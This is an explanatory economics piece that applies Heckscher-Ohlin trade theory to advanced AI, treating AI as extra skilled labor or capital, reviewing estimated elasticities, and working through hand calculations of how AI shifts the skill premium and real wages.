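# Modelling advanced AI as an abundant factor of production: how to work out who gains and who loses with trade theory

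## What trade theory says about an abundant factor

International trade theory explains which goods countries sell to one another and how that trade changes people's incomes. One part of it, the Heckscher-Ohlin model, explains both by each country's relative supplies of land, machines, highly educated workers and workers with little schooling. Some economists now apply the model to artificial intelligence, treating AI as a large new supply of workers or machines. They ask whose pay falls if AI works like millions of extra workers.

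The Carnegie Endowment (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who thinks AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Fortune (2026) reports that some economists compare AI with the "China shock", a term David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson coined for the effect of Chinese imports on American manufacturing. Those imports accounted for 59.3 percent of the manufacturing jobs that the United States lost between 2001 and 2019. Autor is more hopeful about AI. According to Gardels's *How The 'AI Job Shock' Will Differ From The 'China Trade Shock'*, he expects it to raise the pay of nurses and production managers by giving them expertise that only doctors or specialists used to have.

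Trade theory offers a more general answer. In its simplest model, the workers whom AI most resembles lose and the others gain, provided that AI lowers the prices of the goods in which the first group specializes. Explaining why requires six terms and four theorems.

### The terms

A factor of production is an input whose owner is paid for its use. In a bakery, the bakers earn wages, and whoever owns the ovens and the shop earns rent. The textbook chapter *The Heckscher-Ohlin (Factor Proportions) Model* points out that somebody owns every machine, so a machine's earnings always go to a person, a company or a government.

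An economy's endowment of a factor is the quantity it has. Trade depends on the ratio between endowments. A country with ten machines per hundred workers is capital-abundant relative to a country with five per hundred, even if the second country is much larger and has more machines in total.

Factor intensity is a similar comparison between goods. Steel mills use a lot of equipment and few workers, while tomato growers need many people to pick the fruit by hand, so steel is capital-intensive relative to tomatoes. Since firms can change their mix of inputs when wages change, Samuelson (1948), in *International Trade and the Equalisation of Factor Prices*, compared goods at the same wages and rents. Food is land-intensive relative to clothing if food producers would use more land per worker than clothing producers facing the same wages and rents. Jones (1956) pointed out that "abundance" and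 "intensity" can each be interpreted in more than one way. Here, "abundance" refers to the quantity of a factor, not its price.

A factor's real return is what its pay can buy. If a wage rises from $20 to $21 an hour while the price of a loaf of bread rises from $4 to $4.40, the worker's real pay falls, because an hour's work buys about 4.8 loaves instead of five.

The skill premium is the wage of skilled workers divided by the wage of unskilled workers. If engineers earn $60 an hour and warehouse workers earn $20, the premium is 3. "Skilled" is a poor word, since sewing a shirt takes skill too. The 2026 EA Forum post *What will AI do to global inequality*, which applies the Heckscher-Ohlin model to AI, suggests reading "skilled" as "requiring a formal education".

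General equilibrium analysis lets all prices, wages and outputs adjust together. When frost kills a coffee harvest, coffee prices rise, some drinkers switch to tea, tea growers hire, and pickers leave other crops to join them. An analysis of the coffee market alone misses most of this. Likewise, if AI starts drafting contracts, the effects spread beyond the legal market. Lawyers who lose work look for other jobs and push down pay there, and their clients spend the savings on something else.

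### Four results

The standard model has two countries, two goods and two factors. It goes back to a 1919 article by the Swedish economist Eli Heckscher and to *Interregional and International Trade* (1933), in which his student Bertil Ohlin developed the idea. Stolper and Samuelson later built on this work in *Protection and Real Wages* (1941).

The Heckscher-Ohlin theorem holds that a country exports the goods that make heavy use of its abundant factor. Where workers are plentiful, labor-intensive goods are cheap before trade, so once the border opens, merchants buy them there and sell them where they cost more. *What will AI do to global inequality* gives two examples. Bangladesh, where few people have had much schooling, exports t-shirts, and Taiwan, which has many engineers, exports microchips. The pattern can fail because of tastes. Samuelson noted that a country may like the goods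 that use its abundant factor so much that they cost more at home than abroad.

Ohlin's work raised the harder question of whether trade, by making the scarce factor cheaper relative to the abundant one, could leave the scarce factor's owners poorer outright. Irwin (2000), in *Ohlin Versus Stolper-Samuelson?*, writes that Americans of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries argued over whether tariffs helped workers. Ohlin suspected that tariffs could help them. Most economists thought a real loss for so large a group was unlikely, because although labor's share of national income might shrink, trade would raise that income enough to make up for it.

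Stolper and Samuelson proved that, under the model's assumptions, cheaper imports never make up for the fall in wages they cause. Their theorem, in its general form, is that a fall in the price of a good lowers the real return of the factor that the good uses intensively and raises the real return of the other factor. In their example, a country with much capital and few workers grows wheat, which needs a lot of capital per worker, and makes watches, which need little. When trade brings in cheap watches, the watch industry shrinks and releases more workers per unit of capital than wheat farms want at the old wage. The wage has to fall until the farms take everyone on. At the lower wage both industries use more workers per unit of capital, so each worker has less capital to work with and adds less output. An hour's wage therefore buys less wheat and fewer watches, so workers are worse off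 whichever good they prefer.

Both industries can become more labor-heavy even though the country has the same workers and capital as before, because the watch industry, the more labor-heavy of the two, now makes up a smaller part of the economy. It therefore counts for less in the country's average ratio of labor to capital.

Jones (1965), in *The Structure of Simple General Equilibrium Models*, added that if the labor-intensive good gets 10 percent cheaper and the other good's price does not change, the wage falls by more than 10 percent and the pay of the other factor rises. Jones called this the magnification effect. Stolper and Samuelson added that, leaving aside any effect on world prices, the winners gain more than the losers lose, so a government could always compensate the losers and leave everyone better off, though the model does not guarantee that it will.

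The case closest to AI is that of a country acquiring more of a factor. Rybczynski (1955), in *Factor Endowment and Relative Commodity Prices*, proved that if the prices of goods stay the same, the industry that uses the growing factor intensively expands and the other industry shrinks in absolute terms. In the textbook chapter's example, a country with 120 units of labor and 120 of capital makes 24 tons of steel and 24 racks of clothing. When its capital grows by a quarter, to 150, steel output rises by half, to 36 tons, and clothing output drops to 6 racks. The new machines need workers, who can only come from the clothing industry. As that industry shrinks, it also releases capital, which needs still more workers.

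Pay does not change in that example. Jones showed that as long as a country makes both goods, the prices of the goods alone determine what each factor earns. A small open economy, meaning a country that trades at world prices it cannot influence, could therefore take in many machine workers without any fall in the wages of people who do similar work. It would make more of the goods that use such work and less of the others, and sell the surplus abroad.

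That escape isn't available when every country receives the machines at once, because the world as a whole has nobody to sell its surplus to. Rybczynski showed that in a closed economy, more of one factor always makes the good that uses it intensively cheaper relative to the other good, assuming that people buy more of both goods as they get richer. Tastes affect how far the price falls, but not whether it falls. Combined with the Stolper-Samuelson theorem, this result gives the general answer to the opening question. Extra labor of one kind, spread across the whole world, makes the goods that use it intensively cheaper, which lowers the real pay of everyone who supplies that kind of labor.

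Finally, free trade in goods can make wages and rents fully equal across countries, provided that the countries have the same technology and each still makes some of both goods. Ohlin believed that trade moved wages in different countries closer together but never made them equal, and Samuelson taught this until a student challenged it. When Samuelson tried to prove it, he found it was false. Samuelson (1949), in *International Factor-Price Equalisation Once Again*, credited A. P. Lerner with solving the problem first, in a December 1933 report he wrote as a student at the London School of Economics.

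### What the results take for granted

The theorems are exact because their assumptions are strict.

| Assumption | In plain words | Results that rest on it |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect competition | No firm can set its own price, and rivalry drives profits to zero | All four |
| Constant returns to scale | Doubling every input doubles output | All four |
| Factors move between industries | Workers and capital change industry freely, though they never cross a border | All four |
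| Full employment | Everyone has work before and after the change | All four |
| A stable ranking of the goods | The same good is the labor-intensive one at any wage | All four |
| Both goods stay in production | No country gives up one of the goods altogether | Stolper-Samuelson, Rybczynski, equalization |
| Identical technology | Producers everywhere have the same methods and inputs of the same quality | Heckscher-Ohlin, equalization |

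Stolper and Samuelson found that their result holds for any number of goods, but that three or more factors "seriously modify the inevitability of our conclusions". With that many factors, even the meaning of a scarce factor becomes unclear. Jones (2006), in a history of the theorem that shares their paper's title, *Protection and Real Wages*, reports only qualified success for later attempts to extend it.

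Once a country has specialized completely and stopped making watches, any further fall in their price is purely a gain for its workers, who buy watches and no longer compete with imported ones. Whether workers gain overall then depends on the share of their income they spend on watches.

Samuelson thought it would be folly to draw startling conclusions from such a simplified model, though he also believed that "strong simple cases often point the way to an element of truth". Economists have since found plenty of data that the theorems fit badly.

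### Why imports and machines look alike

An example in Samuelson's 1948 paper shows why economists who study AI use trade theory. America has 100 units of land and 100 workers, while Europe has 55 units of land and 100 workers. If people can move freely, about 29 European workers move to America, which makes land per worker equal in both places. American workers then earn less than before because each has less land to work with.

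If people stay at home and only goods move, America puts 20 workers and 80 units of land into food, and 80 workers and 20 units of land into clothing. Europe puts 8 workers and 32 units of land into food, and 92 workers and 23 units of land into clothing. On both continents, food uses four units of land per worker and clothing uses four workers per unit of land. Those are the same proportions as under free migration, so pay is the same too. European labor reaches America in the form of clothing, and free trade lowers American workers' pay by exactly as much as open borders would.

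Samuelson did not discuss machines, but his example can be extended to them. Suppose America admits neither migrants nor goods but gains 29 machines, each able to do one worker's job in farming or clothing. Economists measure such machines by the work they do, in effective units of labor, so America now has 129 units of labor to 100 of land, the same ratio that migration produced. If Americans and the machines' owners have the same tastes as the rest of the world, the wage also falls to the same level. In this model, migrants, imported shirts and sewing robots all lower the wage by making labor less scarce relative to land.

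Athey and Scott Morton (2025) build on this likeness in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, observing that economists can model the arrival of a new technology much like a new input that becomes available through trade. In their simplest version, one of two industries can buy AI from a foreign supplier. An infinite price means that AI is unavailable, and a falling price works like the opening of a border. At fixed world prices for goods, cheaper AI raises national income and the wage of one kind of worker but lowers the wage of the other. In the earlier case, a small open economy took in machine workers without lowering anyone's wage. The results differ because Athey and Scott Morton let only one industry use AI, which lowers costs there and not in the other, whereas the machines in the earlier case can work in both industries alongside people and earn the same wage.

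*What will AI do to global inequality* models the world as two regions, a North with many skilled workers and a South with many unskilled ones, and treats AI as a perfect substitute for skilled labor. In the model, as the supply of AI grows without limit, skilled workers eventually earn no more than unskilled ones. Because the North has more skilled workers, wages in the two regions move closer together.

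Trade is an imperfect analogy for AI because a migrant or foreign garment worker receives the wage for their work, while AI's earnings go to whoever owns the models, chips and data centers. Two economies with identical wages can therefore distribute income very differently, depending on who owns the AI.

Stolper and Samuelson described the other limit in a footnote objecting to the economist Gottfried Haberler's comparison of the effects of trade with those of an invention. They argued that trade leaves methods of production unchanged and has definite effects on pay, whereas an invention changes the methods, so nothing definite follows about what each factor adds to output. In the model, an AI system that reads X-rays in a radiologist's place counts as one more radiologist. But a system that lets a nurse do half of a radiologist's work changes how many nurses and radiologists a hospital wants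 at any given wage, so the theorems for an abundant factor no longer apply directly.

### The steps of the analysis

Applying this reasoning to AI starts with deciding whether AI counts as skilled labor, unskilled labor, capital or something new. The next step is to work out wages with two goods and two kinds of labor, a case small enough to check by hand. Capital, land and goods that are not traded internationally come after that, because the simple results start to fail when there are more factors. AI may also take over parts of a job and leave the rest to people, so the analysis has to be in terms of tasks. The model also has to include growth in the supply of AI over time, as happens in reality, and specify who receives the income AI earns. Those choices should be settled before putting numbers into the model and comparing its predictions with evidence.

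## Choosing what kind of factor AI is

Suppose a law firm starts using software that does the work of ten paralegals. To put this into a trade model, an economist has to decide whether to treat the software as ten skilled workers, a new kind of machine, or a service the firm rents by the month. That choice determines whom AI competes with and who receives the money it earns, so it settles part of the result before any calculation begins.

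| AI enters the model as | What the analyst assumes | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Extra skilled labor | AI does the whole job, so a unit of its work costs the same as a graduate's | Desk work that AI can finish alone |
| Extra labor of every kind | Machines do physical work as readily as desk work | A future with capable, cheap robots |
| A separate kind of capital | AI replaces some workers more easily than others, at a rate the analyst must supply | Firms that still combine AI with people |
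| An input with a price | Firms buy as much as they want at a price set elsewhere | A country or industry that imports AI |
| A change in who does which tasks | AI takes over parts of jobs and people keep the rest | Jobs that AI can only partly do |

The simplest choice is to treat AI as extra skilled labor, as the EA Forum post on global inequality does. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) similarly divides labor into a kind that AI can replace and a kind that it can't. As long as firms use both AI and the replaceable workers, the two must cost the same per unit of work. If AI were cheaper, nobody would hire the workers until their wage dropped to match. Choosing this option therefore means assuming from the start that these workers' pay falls with the price of AI.

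If AI and robots double the supply of both skilled and unskilled labor, neither becomes scarcer relative to the other, so the skill premium doesn't change in a model with only those two factors. Workers as a group may still lose relative to the owners of land and capital.

That option looks premature. Bloom, Prettner and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the skill premium*, note that people use AI to diagnose diseases, write reports and write code, which is mostly graduates' work, while industrial robots mainly replace less-educated workers in routine manual jobs. They value the industrial robots in use in 2019 at $17.3 billion, against $69 trillion of ordinary physical capital, or about 25 cents for every $1,000. Spending on AI has grown much faster. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank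 of Cleveland, estimate that the stock of AI capital, adjusted for chip quality, rose from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, and the robot figure is seven years old, but robots would have to become far more common before they added to physical labor the way AI now adds to desk work.

Whether AI replaces graduates or assists them is harder to settle. Luduvice and Pinheiro cite one study that found a 13 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and another in which firms that adopted AI employed more people, even in occupations that AI seemed likely to displace. The first supports treating AI as extra skilled labor, and the second supports treating it as capital that firms combine with people. But a firm that adopts AI may grow by taking customers from its rivals, which adds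 nothing to national employment.

If AI is modelled as an input with a price, its earnings go to whoever sells it. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of developing economies, takes this approach, with firms importing AI each period. On the task-based approach, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) objects that the other approaches treat how easily workers can be replaced as a fixed feature of technology, when it depends on how firms organize work.

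### What the elasticity commits you to

An analyst who treats AI as separate capital has to say how easily it replaces labor. The elasticity of substitution measures this. If the elasticity is 2, a 10 percent rise in the price of AI relative to wages makes firms use about 20 percent less AI relative to labor. If it is infinite, AI and labor are perfect substitutes, and the model reduces to the case of extra skilled labor. If it is zero, firms use them in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses.

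Economists call two inputs "gross substitutes" when the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1 and "gross complements" when it is below 1. AI can raise wages even when it is a gross substitute for labor, as *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) shows. In its model, labor and AI combine with an elasticity of 2, and the combination then works with physical capital such as buildings and machines. Extra AI raises output, which raises demand for workers, but it also competes with them for physical capital. The average wage rises if the elasticity between physical capital and the labor-AI combination is greater than the labor-AI elasticity multiplied by capital's share of income. With a share of about a third, the threshold is about 0.67. If the elasticity with physical capital is 1, the most common assumption, AI raises the average wage for any labor-AI elasticity below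 3.

### Why better workers count as more workers

Suppose a new tool lets each of 100 bookkeepers do 50% more work. If output depends only on how much bookkeeping gets done, the economy produces exactly what it would have produced with 150 bookkeepers and the old tool. Output is F(A × L, T), where L is the number of workers, A is the work each one does and T is the other factor. Since only the product A × L matters, technical change that multiplies the work each unit of a factor does is equivalent to a larger endowment of that factor, measured in effective units.

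Jones worked this out for the two-good model by splitting any technical change into two effects. One enters the equations exactly as a larger endowment would. The other enters as an industry subsidy would, because costs fall most in the industries that rely most on the improved factor. When the factor improves by the same proportion everywhere, measuring pay per effective unit removes the subsidy effect and leaves only the larger endowment. Among earlier articles on the subject, Jones singled out Findlay and Grubert (1959), *Factor intensities, technological progress, and the terms of trade*.

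The equivalence holds for production and prices, but not for pay per person. AI that did the work of 50 bookkeepers would also bring the total to 150 units, and a unit of bookkeeping would earn the same as it does with the tool. But a bookkeeper with the tool sells one and a half units and keeps all the pay, while a bookkeeper working alongside the AI would sell only one unit, and the AI's owner would be paid for the other 50 units.

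In an economy with a single industry, a formula from *Jobs and technology in general equilibrium* (Baldwin, Haaland and Venables, 2021) gives different wage effects for AI that makes workers more productive and AI that acts as additional workers. If the elasticity of substitution between bookkeepers and other workers is 2, a tool that makes bookkeepers 10 percent more productive raises their relative wage by about 5 percent, whereas AI equivalent to 10 percent more bookkeepers lowers it by about 5 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, the tool lowers their relative wage by about 10 percent and the additional AI bookkeepers lower it by about 20 percent.

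With two industries, the result also depends on the elasticity of demand, which is how much more customers buy when prices fall. Baldwin and colleagues found that when one kind of worker becomes more productive in both industries, the real wage of the other kind always rises. The workers who became more productive also gain if both elasticities are high enough.

Measuring a factor in effective units requires a single conversion rate, and the evidence that one exists is mixed. Trefler (1993), in *International Factor Price Differences*, let each factor be more productive in some countries than in others, and found that this explained much of the trade in the labor and capital embodied in goods. Fisher and Marshall (2010), in *Leontief Was Not Right After All*, tested the idea directly with data on the factors each industry uses, and found strong evidence against it. If one country's workers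 are half as productive as another's, the idea implies that they need twice as much labor to make every good, but actual productivity differences vary by industry. *Endowments, Skill-Biased Technology, and Factor Prices*, which covers 38 countries, keeps differences in factor productivity as part of the explanation, alongside differences in endowments and factor prices.

A single conversion rate probably fits AI less well than it fits workers. A system might do the work of five programmers in a software firm but only half a nurse in a hospital, so "a million AI workers" isn't a well-defined endowment. The analyst then needs a separate count for each industry, and the subsidy effect returns.

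### Robots for some workers, AI for others

Bloom and colleagues treat AI as a separate kind of capital that replaces graduates, and robots as another kind that replaces everyone else. Their production function is:

$$Y = K^{\alpha}\left[\beta_3\left(\beta_1 L_u^{\theta} + (1-\beta_1)P^{\theta}\right)^{\gamma/\theta} + (1-\beta_3)\left(\beta_2 L_s^{\varphi} + (1-\beta_2)G^{\varphi}\right)^{\gamma/\varphi}\right]^{(1-\alpha)/\gamma}$$

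Y is output and K is ordinary capital such as assembly lines. The first inner bracket is low-skill work, done by low-skilled workers (L with subscript u) and robots (P). The second is high-skill work, done by high-skilled workers (L with subscript s) and AI (G). The β terms are weights. The three remaining exponents set the elasticities: θ between low-skilled workers and robots, φ between high-skilled workers and AI, and γ between the two kinds of work. Each elasticity equals 1/(1 − exponent), so an exponent of 1/2 means an elasticity of 2.

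In a competitive economy, each wage equals what one more worker adds to output. Comparing how the two wages change as G grows shows that AI lowers the skill premium if and only if φ is greater than γ, meaning that AI can replace high-skilled workers more easily than low-skilled workers can.

Suppose a hospital installs AI to read scans. The AI competes with radiologists, which pushes their pay down. It also makes scans cheaper, so the hospital orders more of them and relies less on other care, which reduces its demand for orderlies. If AI replaces radiologists easily but scans are a poor replacement for orderlies' work, radiologists lose more than orderlies. If AI replaces radiologists poorly but scans can replace a lot of other care, radiologists' pay rises relative to orderlies' pay.

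In their numerical example, Bloom and colleagues set γ at 1/3 and φ at 1/2, which means elasticities of 1.5 and 2. Without AI, high-skilled workers earn 2.00 times as much as low-skilled workers. This wage ratio falls to 1.62 when the stock of AI is worth as much as the stock of robots, and to 1.52 when it is worth twice as much. But the value of φ is an assumption. They chose it so that AI would replace graduates less easily than robots replace factory workers, and they call for precise estimates of the elasticities. If φ were 1/5, the elasticity between AI and graduates would be 1.25 instead of 2. With every other setting unchanged, a stock of AI worth as much as the stock of robots would then raise the wage ratio by about 11 percent instead of cutting it by 19 percent.

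Robots have the opposite effect on the skill premium. *Artificial Intelligence and the Skill Premium* (Bloom, Prettner and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the paper, lets the stocks of both AI and robots grow. The premium is highest, and low-skilled workers' pay is lowest, when there are many robots and no AI. When AI and robots increase together, low-skilled wages can rise. A forecast that AI will narrow inequality therefore depends on robots not catching up quickly.

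### An estimate from American data

Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate the elasticities that Bloom and colleagues assumed, using annual American data from 1963 to 2024. Their production function is also nested, but AI replaces or assists a bundle of college graduates and equipment that excludes low-skilled workers. They use the generalized method of moments to choose values for seven parameters so that the model comes as close as possible to satisfying 22 conditions. These include matching the ratio of graduates' total pay to other workers', matching labor's share of national income, and earning the same return on a dollar invested in AI as on one invested in buildings.

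The paper uses the country's stock of computers and related equipment as a stand-in for AI because its data series for AI chips is short. The conditions specific to AI apply only from 2013. To help determine them, the paper builds a price index for AI chips that adjusts for speed, memory and power use. The index fell by 97 percent between 2013 and 2024.

| Inputs | Estimated elasticity |
|---|---|
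| AI and the bundle of high-skilled workers and equipment | 0.89 |
| High-skilled workers and equipment | 0.24 |
| The high-skill bundle, including AI, and low-skilled workers | 2.7 |

The elasticity of 0.89 is between AI and the bundle of graduates and their equipment, not between AI and labor. Bloom and colleagues allow only elasticities above 1, but their condition still applies. AI replaces the high-skill bundle less easily than low-skilled workers do (0.89 against 2.7), so a larger stock of AI should raise the skill premium. In Luduvice and Pinheiro's model, halving the price of AI raises the premium from 1.82 to 1.85 and output by 1 percent.

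They also try doubling AI's weight in the production function, which they interpret as AI taking over more tasks. The stock of AI grows by 81 percent, nearly as much as the 89 percent that follows from the price cut, but output falls by 1.9 percent because the economy comes to depend on an input it has little of. The premium drops to 1.73. "More AI" can therefore raise or lower the premium in the same model, depending on whether the analyst means cheaper AI or AI taking over more tasks.

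Given the model's assumptions, the estimate holds up well. Re-estimating the model on 500 resampled versions of the data gave an AI elasticity below 1 every time, mostly between 0.76 and 0.95. The search started among values below 1, which could have favoured that result, but a separate check found that values above 1 fit the data much worse. Starting the AI period in 1995, 2000 or 2005 gives an elasticity between 0.89 and 0.92.

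That stability is also a reason for doubt, because if the answer is the same when "AI" begins in 1995, the estimate is mostly about computers. The AI conditions use about eleven years of annual data, and in most of those years AI couldn't draft a contract or write a working program. The estimate is good evidence that computing has complemented graduates so far, but weak evidence about systems that can do a graduate's whole job.

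### The case for scale and knowledge

Goldfarb and Trefler (2018), in *AI and International Trade*, doubt that endowments are the right starting point. They argue that the size of firms and industries, and how knowledge spreads, determine which countries succeed in AI.

Data is one source of economies of scale, although its returns diminish. Prediction error falls only with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times the data. Goldfarb and Trefler point out that size still matters for rare searches. A search engine with billions of queries may have seen a particular question only two or three times, and a larger rival will have seen it more often. Better answers bring more users, who bring more data. AI teams are also expensive, so they pay off best in companies that can use them across many products, as Alphabet does in search, video and self-driving cars.

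Whether scale favors particular countries depends on whether its benefits cross borders. In Goldfarb and Trefler's formula, a firm's output is Q^α × F(L, K), where L and K are its labor and capital, Q is the output of the whole industry and α lies between 0 and 1. If Q is the industry's output in one country and α is 0.1, a country whose industry is twice as large gets about 7 percent more output from the same workers and machines, and it can capture the whole world market. If Q is the industry's output worldwide, every country benefits equally, so scale gives none an advantage.

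The evidence is mixed on whether the benefits of scale in AI spread across borders. Researchers publish their algorithms and move between countries, and a study of memory chips in the 1980s found that the benefits of scale were entirely international. But AI experts cluster in a few cities, and companies open offices where the experts live. Goldfarb and Trefler acknowledge that nobody had measured how far the benefits of scale spread in AI.

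An endowment modeller can reply that Goldfarb and Trefler are answering different questions, about where the AI industry will settle and whether governments should subsidize it. What matters for wages is how much AI work employers can use, and a firm in Dhaka that rents a model built in California adds the same effective units as one that rents a model built locally. Goldfarb and Trefler themselves start from an endowment model, in which a country with more scientists has a larger search-engine industry and exports more of its services, and add scale later.

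The objection still applies to the theorems' assumption of perfect competition. If data advantages leave only a few suppliers, they can charge more than AI costs to provide. Employers then use less of it, wages fall by less than the endowment model predicts for AI sold at cost, and part of the gain goes to AI's owners as rents. An endowment model can give the right wages for a given quantity of AI, but it can't explain what determines that quantity.

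### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to count AI as both labor and capital. Imagine an economy with 100 workers and 100 units of capital, to which investors add 10 units of chips that do the work of 10 people. An analyst who counts the chips only as labor records 110 units of labor and 100 of capital, so labor becomes more abundant relative to capital. Recording 110 of each leaves the ratio at one to one, and the model predicts no change in wages only because it counts the chips twice. Luduvice and Pinheiro avoid this by removing computers from their equipment series from the year they start counting them as AI. If investors pay for the chips by building fewer factories, the right entry is 110 units of labor and 90 of capital.

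An elasticity chosen to produce the conclusion is harder to spot, because it often comes with a respectable citation. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) finds that its welfare results depend mainly on the elasticity between AI and other inputs, yet it relies on an estimate of 0.5 to 0.8 for information technology and labor between 1980 and 2019. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* is more careful, noting that a similar range of 0.5 to 0.7 describes ordinary capital and may not apply to AI. The best remedy is to work out the value at which the conclusion reverses, as *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* does, and then check whether the evidence puts the elasticity above or below it. A reader can test someone else's claim that AI will shrink the skill premium in the same way, using the elasticity between AI and graduates and the elasticity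 between graduates and other workers.

An elasticity estimated for a whole economy can also be wrong for a single firm. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* describes a result by the economist Hendrik Houthakker, who showed that an economy can have an elasticity of 1 even if each firm uses inputs in fixed proportions, with an elasticity of zero. The economy's mix of inputs changes because some firms grow and others shrink, even though no firm changes its methods. So we can't use the Cleveland estimate to predict how many paralegals a law firm's software will replace, or a law firm's experience to predict what AI will do to the skill premium.

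## Working out wages with two goods and two kinds of labor

If an analyst counts AI as extra skilled labor, a model with two goods and two kinds of worker is enough to work out by hand who gains and by how much. The answer depends heavily on whether one country gets the AI or all of them do.

### The reference economy

The calculations below all start from a reference economy that has 50 skilled and 100 unskilled workers and makes services and garments. The worker numbers can be read as thousands of people, since fractions of a worker appear later. Services firms pay 75 percent of their costs to skilled workers and 25 percent to unskilled workers. Garment firms do the reverse. Households spend half their income on each good.

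A technology with constant cost shares, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, has an elasticity of substitution of 1. Households spend constant shares of their income on the two goods, so the elasticity of demand is also 1. These values are assumptions that keep the arithmetic simple, not estimates.

The shares determine the skill premium. Skilled workers receive 75 percent of what households spend on services and 25 percent of what they spend on garments, which adds up to half of all income. Unskilled workers receive the other half. There are 50 skilled workers and 100 unskilled workers, so a skilled worker earns twice as much as an unskilled one, and the premium is 2. Services employ 37.5 skilled and 25 unskilled workers, and garments employ 12.5 skilled and 75 unskilled.

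When prices change, money wages alone are a poor guide to what workers can buy, so it helps to measure pay in baskets, where a basket is the mix of services and garments that a household buys. If households always spend half their budget on each good, the price of a basket is the square root of the product of the two prices. A skilled worker earns 1.414 baskets, an unskilled worker earns 0.707, and total pay is 141.4.

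### From prices to wages

Competition drives profits to zero, so the price of a good equals what it costs to make. Write $w_s$ and $w_u$ for the skilled and unskilled wage, $p_1$ for the price of services and $p_2$ for the price of garments. With units of each good chosen to avoid stray constants, the two zero-profit conditions are:

$$p_1 = w_s^{0.75}\,w_u^{0.25} \qquad\qquad p_2 = w_s^{0.25}\,w_u^{0.75}$$

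There are two equations and two unknown wages, so the prices of the goods determine what both kinds of worker earn:

$$w_s = p_1^{1.5}\,p_2^{-0.5} \qquad\qquad w_u = p_1^{-0.5}\,p_2^{1.5}$$

If the price of services falls by 10 percent and the price of garments doesn't change, the skilled wage is multiplied by 0.9^1.5 = 0.854, so it falls by 14.6 percent. The unskilled wage is multiplied by 0.9^(−0.5) = 1.054, so it rises by 5.4 percent.

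This is Jones's magnification effect. Garments still sell for the same price, so they must still cost the same to make, and if one wage falls the other has to rise. Services have to become 10 percent cheaper to make, and since unskilled workers now cost more, skilled pay must fall by more than 10 percent. A skilled worker can afford 14.6 percent fewer garments than before and 5.1 percent less in services, so skilled workers lose even if they buy only services. Measured in baskets, skilled pay falls by 10 percent and unskilled pay rises by 11 percent.

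As a general rule, according to Haskel (2000), *The Trade and Labour Approaches to Wage Inequality*, the percentage change in the skill premium is approximately the percentage change in the relative price of the two goods divided by the gap between the industries' skilled cost shares. Here the gap is 0.5, so the premium changes by about twice as much as the price, and the exact fall is 19 percent. If the skilled shares were 60 and 40 percent instead of 75 and 25, the same price cut would lower the premium by 41 percent. The more similar the industries' mix of workers, the more wages must change to shift the industries' relative costs by a given amount.

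The equations also assume one skilled wage for the whole economy, so the 12.5 skilled workers in the garment industry lose 14.6 percent too, even though the price of clothes hasn't changed. Haskel illustrates this with *The Full Monty*, a film about unemployed steelworkers in northern England, one of whom takes a job as a security guard in a supermarket. Security guards don't compete with imports, but if foreign steel closes the mills, more people want the guard's job and its pay falls.

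### AI arrives everywhere

Suppose the reference economy is the whole world, and it gains 50 AI workers, each able to do what one skilled worker does in either industry. Skilled labor in effective units doubles from 50 to 100. It still receives half of all income, so the premium falls from 2 to 1. With $S$ and $U$ for the quantities of skilled and unskilled labor and $P$ for the price of a basket, real wages are:

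$$\frac{w_s}{P} = \sqrt{\frac{U}{S}} \qquad\qquad \frac{w_u}{P} = \sqrt{\frac{S}{U}}$$

Both wages become 1. Skilled workers used to earn 1.414, so they lose 29 percent, and unskilled workers used to earn 0.707, so they gain 41 percent.

Total human pay rises from 141.4 to 150 baskets, because unskilled workers as a group gain 29.3 and skilled workers as a group lose 20.7. World income rises by 58.6, but the AI's owners collect only 50 of that. Under competition, every AI worker is paid what the last one to arrive adds to output, and the earlier ones add more. The remaining 8.6 goes to people through cheaper services.

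With 150 AI workers instead of 50, skilled pay drops to 0.707, half its starting level, and unskilled pay doubles. Skilled workers would then earn half as much as unskilled ones, which is implausible unless graduates cannot do unskilled work such as sewing. If they can, they start taking unskilled jobs once the premium falls to 1, where the two wages are equal. From the 50th AI worker to the 150th, everybody earns 1.00, because more AI only moves more graduates into unskilled work, and the people already doing that work stop gaining. Beyond 150, AI does all the skilled work, people do all the unskilled work, and everyone's pay rises as AI grows. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI and Policies to Mitigate* finds a similar path for a different reason. In its model, firms need labor to produce AI. The pay of replaceable workers falls during the transition because demand for their labor drops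 more in making final goods than it rises in producing AI, and their pay starts rising again once the transition is over.

These results depend on wages being free to fall. *Technology, Unemployment, and Relative Wages in a Global Economy* (Davis 1996) models a world in which American wages adjust but Europe has a minimum wage for unskilled workers. Because wages and goods prices are tied together, a fixed wage also fixes the prices, so employment adjusts instead. The same would happen if laws or professional bodies everywhere held the skilled wage at 1.414. At that wage the world employs only 50 units of skilled labor, and if AI is very slightly cheaper than people, it replaces all 50. World income stays at 141.4, unskilled workers gain nothing, and the 70.7 that skilled workers used to earn goes to the AI's owners.

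The size of the wage change depends on the elasticities. If the elasticities of substitution in both industries and the elasticity of demand were all 2, the first 50 AI workers would cut skilled pay by 15 percent instead of 29. If they were all 0.5, skilled pay would fall by 56 percent.

The fall in the price of services can be a very misleading guide to AI's effect on wages. In the reference economy, 50 AI workers halve the skill premium and make services 29 percent cheaper relative to garments. If skilled labor's share of costs were 60 percent in services and 40 percent in garments, the same AI workers would still halve the premium but make services only 13 percent cheaper relative to garments.

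### One small country has AI to itself

Now suppose the reference economy is a small open economy, trading at world prices that match its own, and that it alone gets the 50 AI workers. Prices stay the same and the country still makes both goods, so wages don't change, as Jones showed. Trade economists call this factor-price insensitivity.

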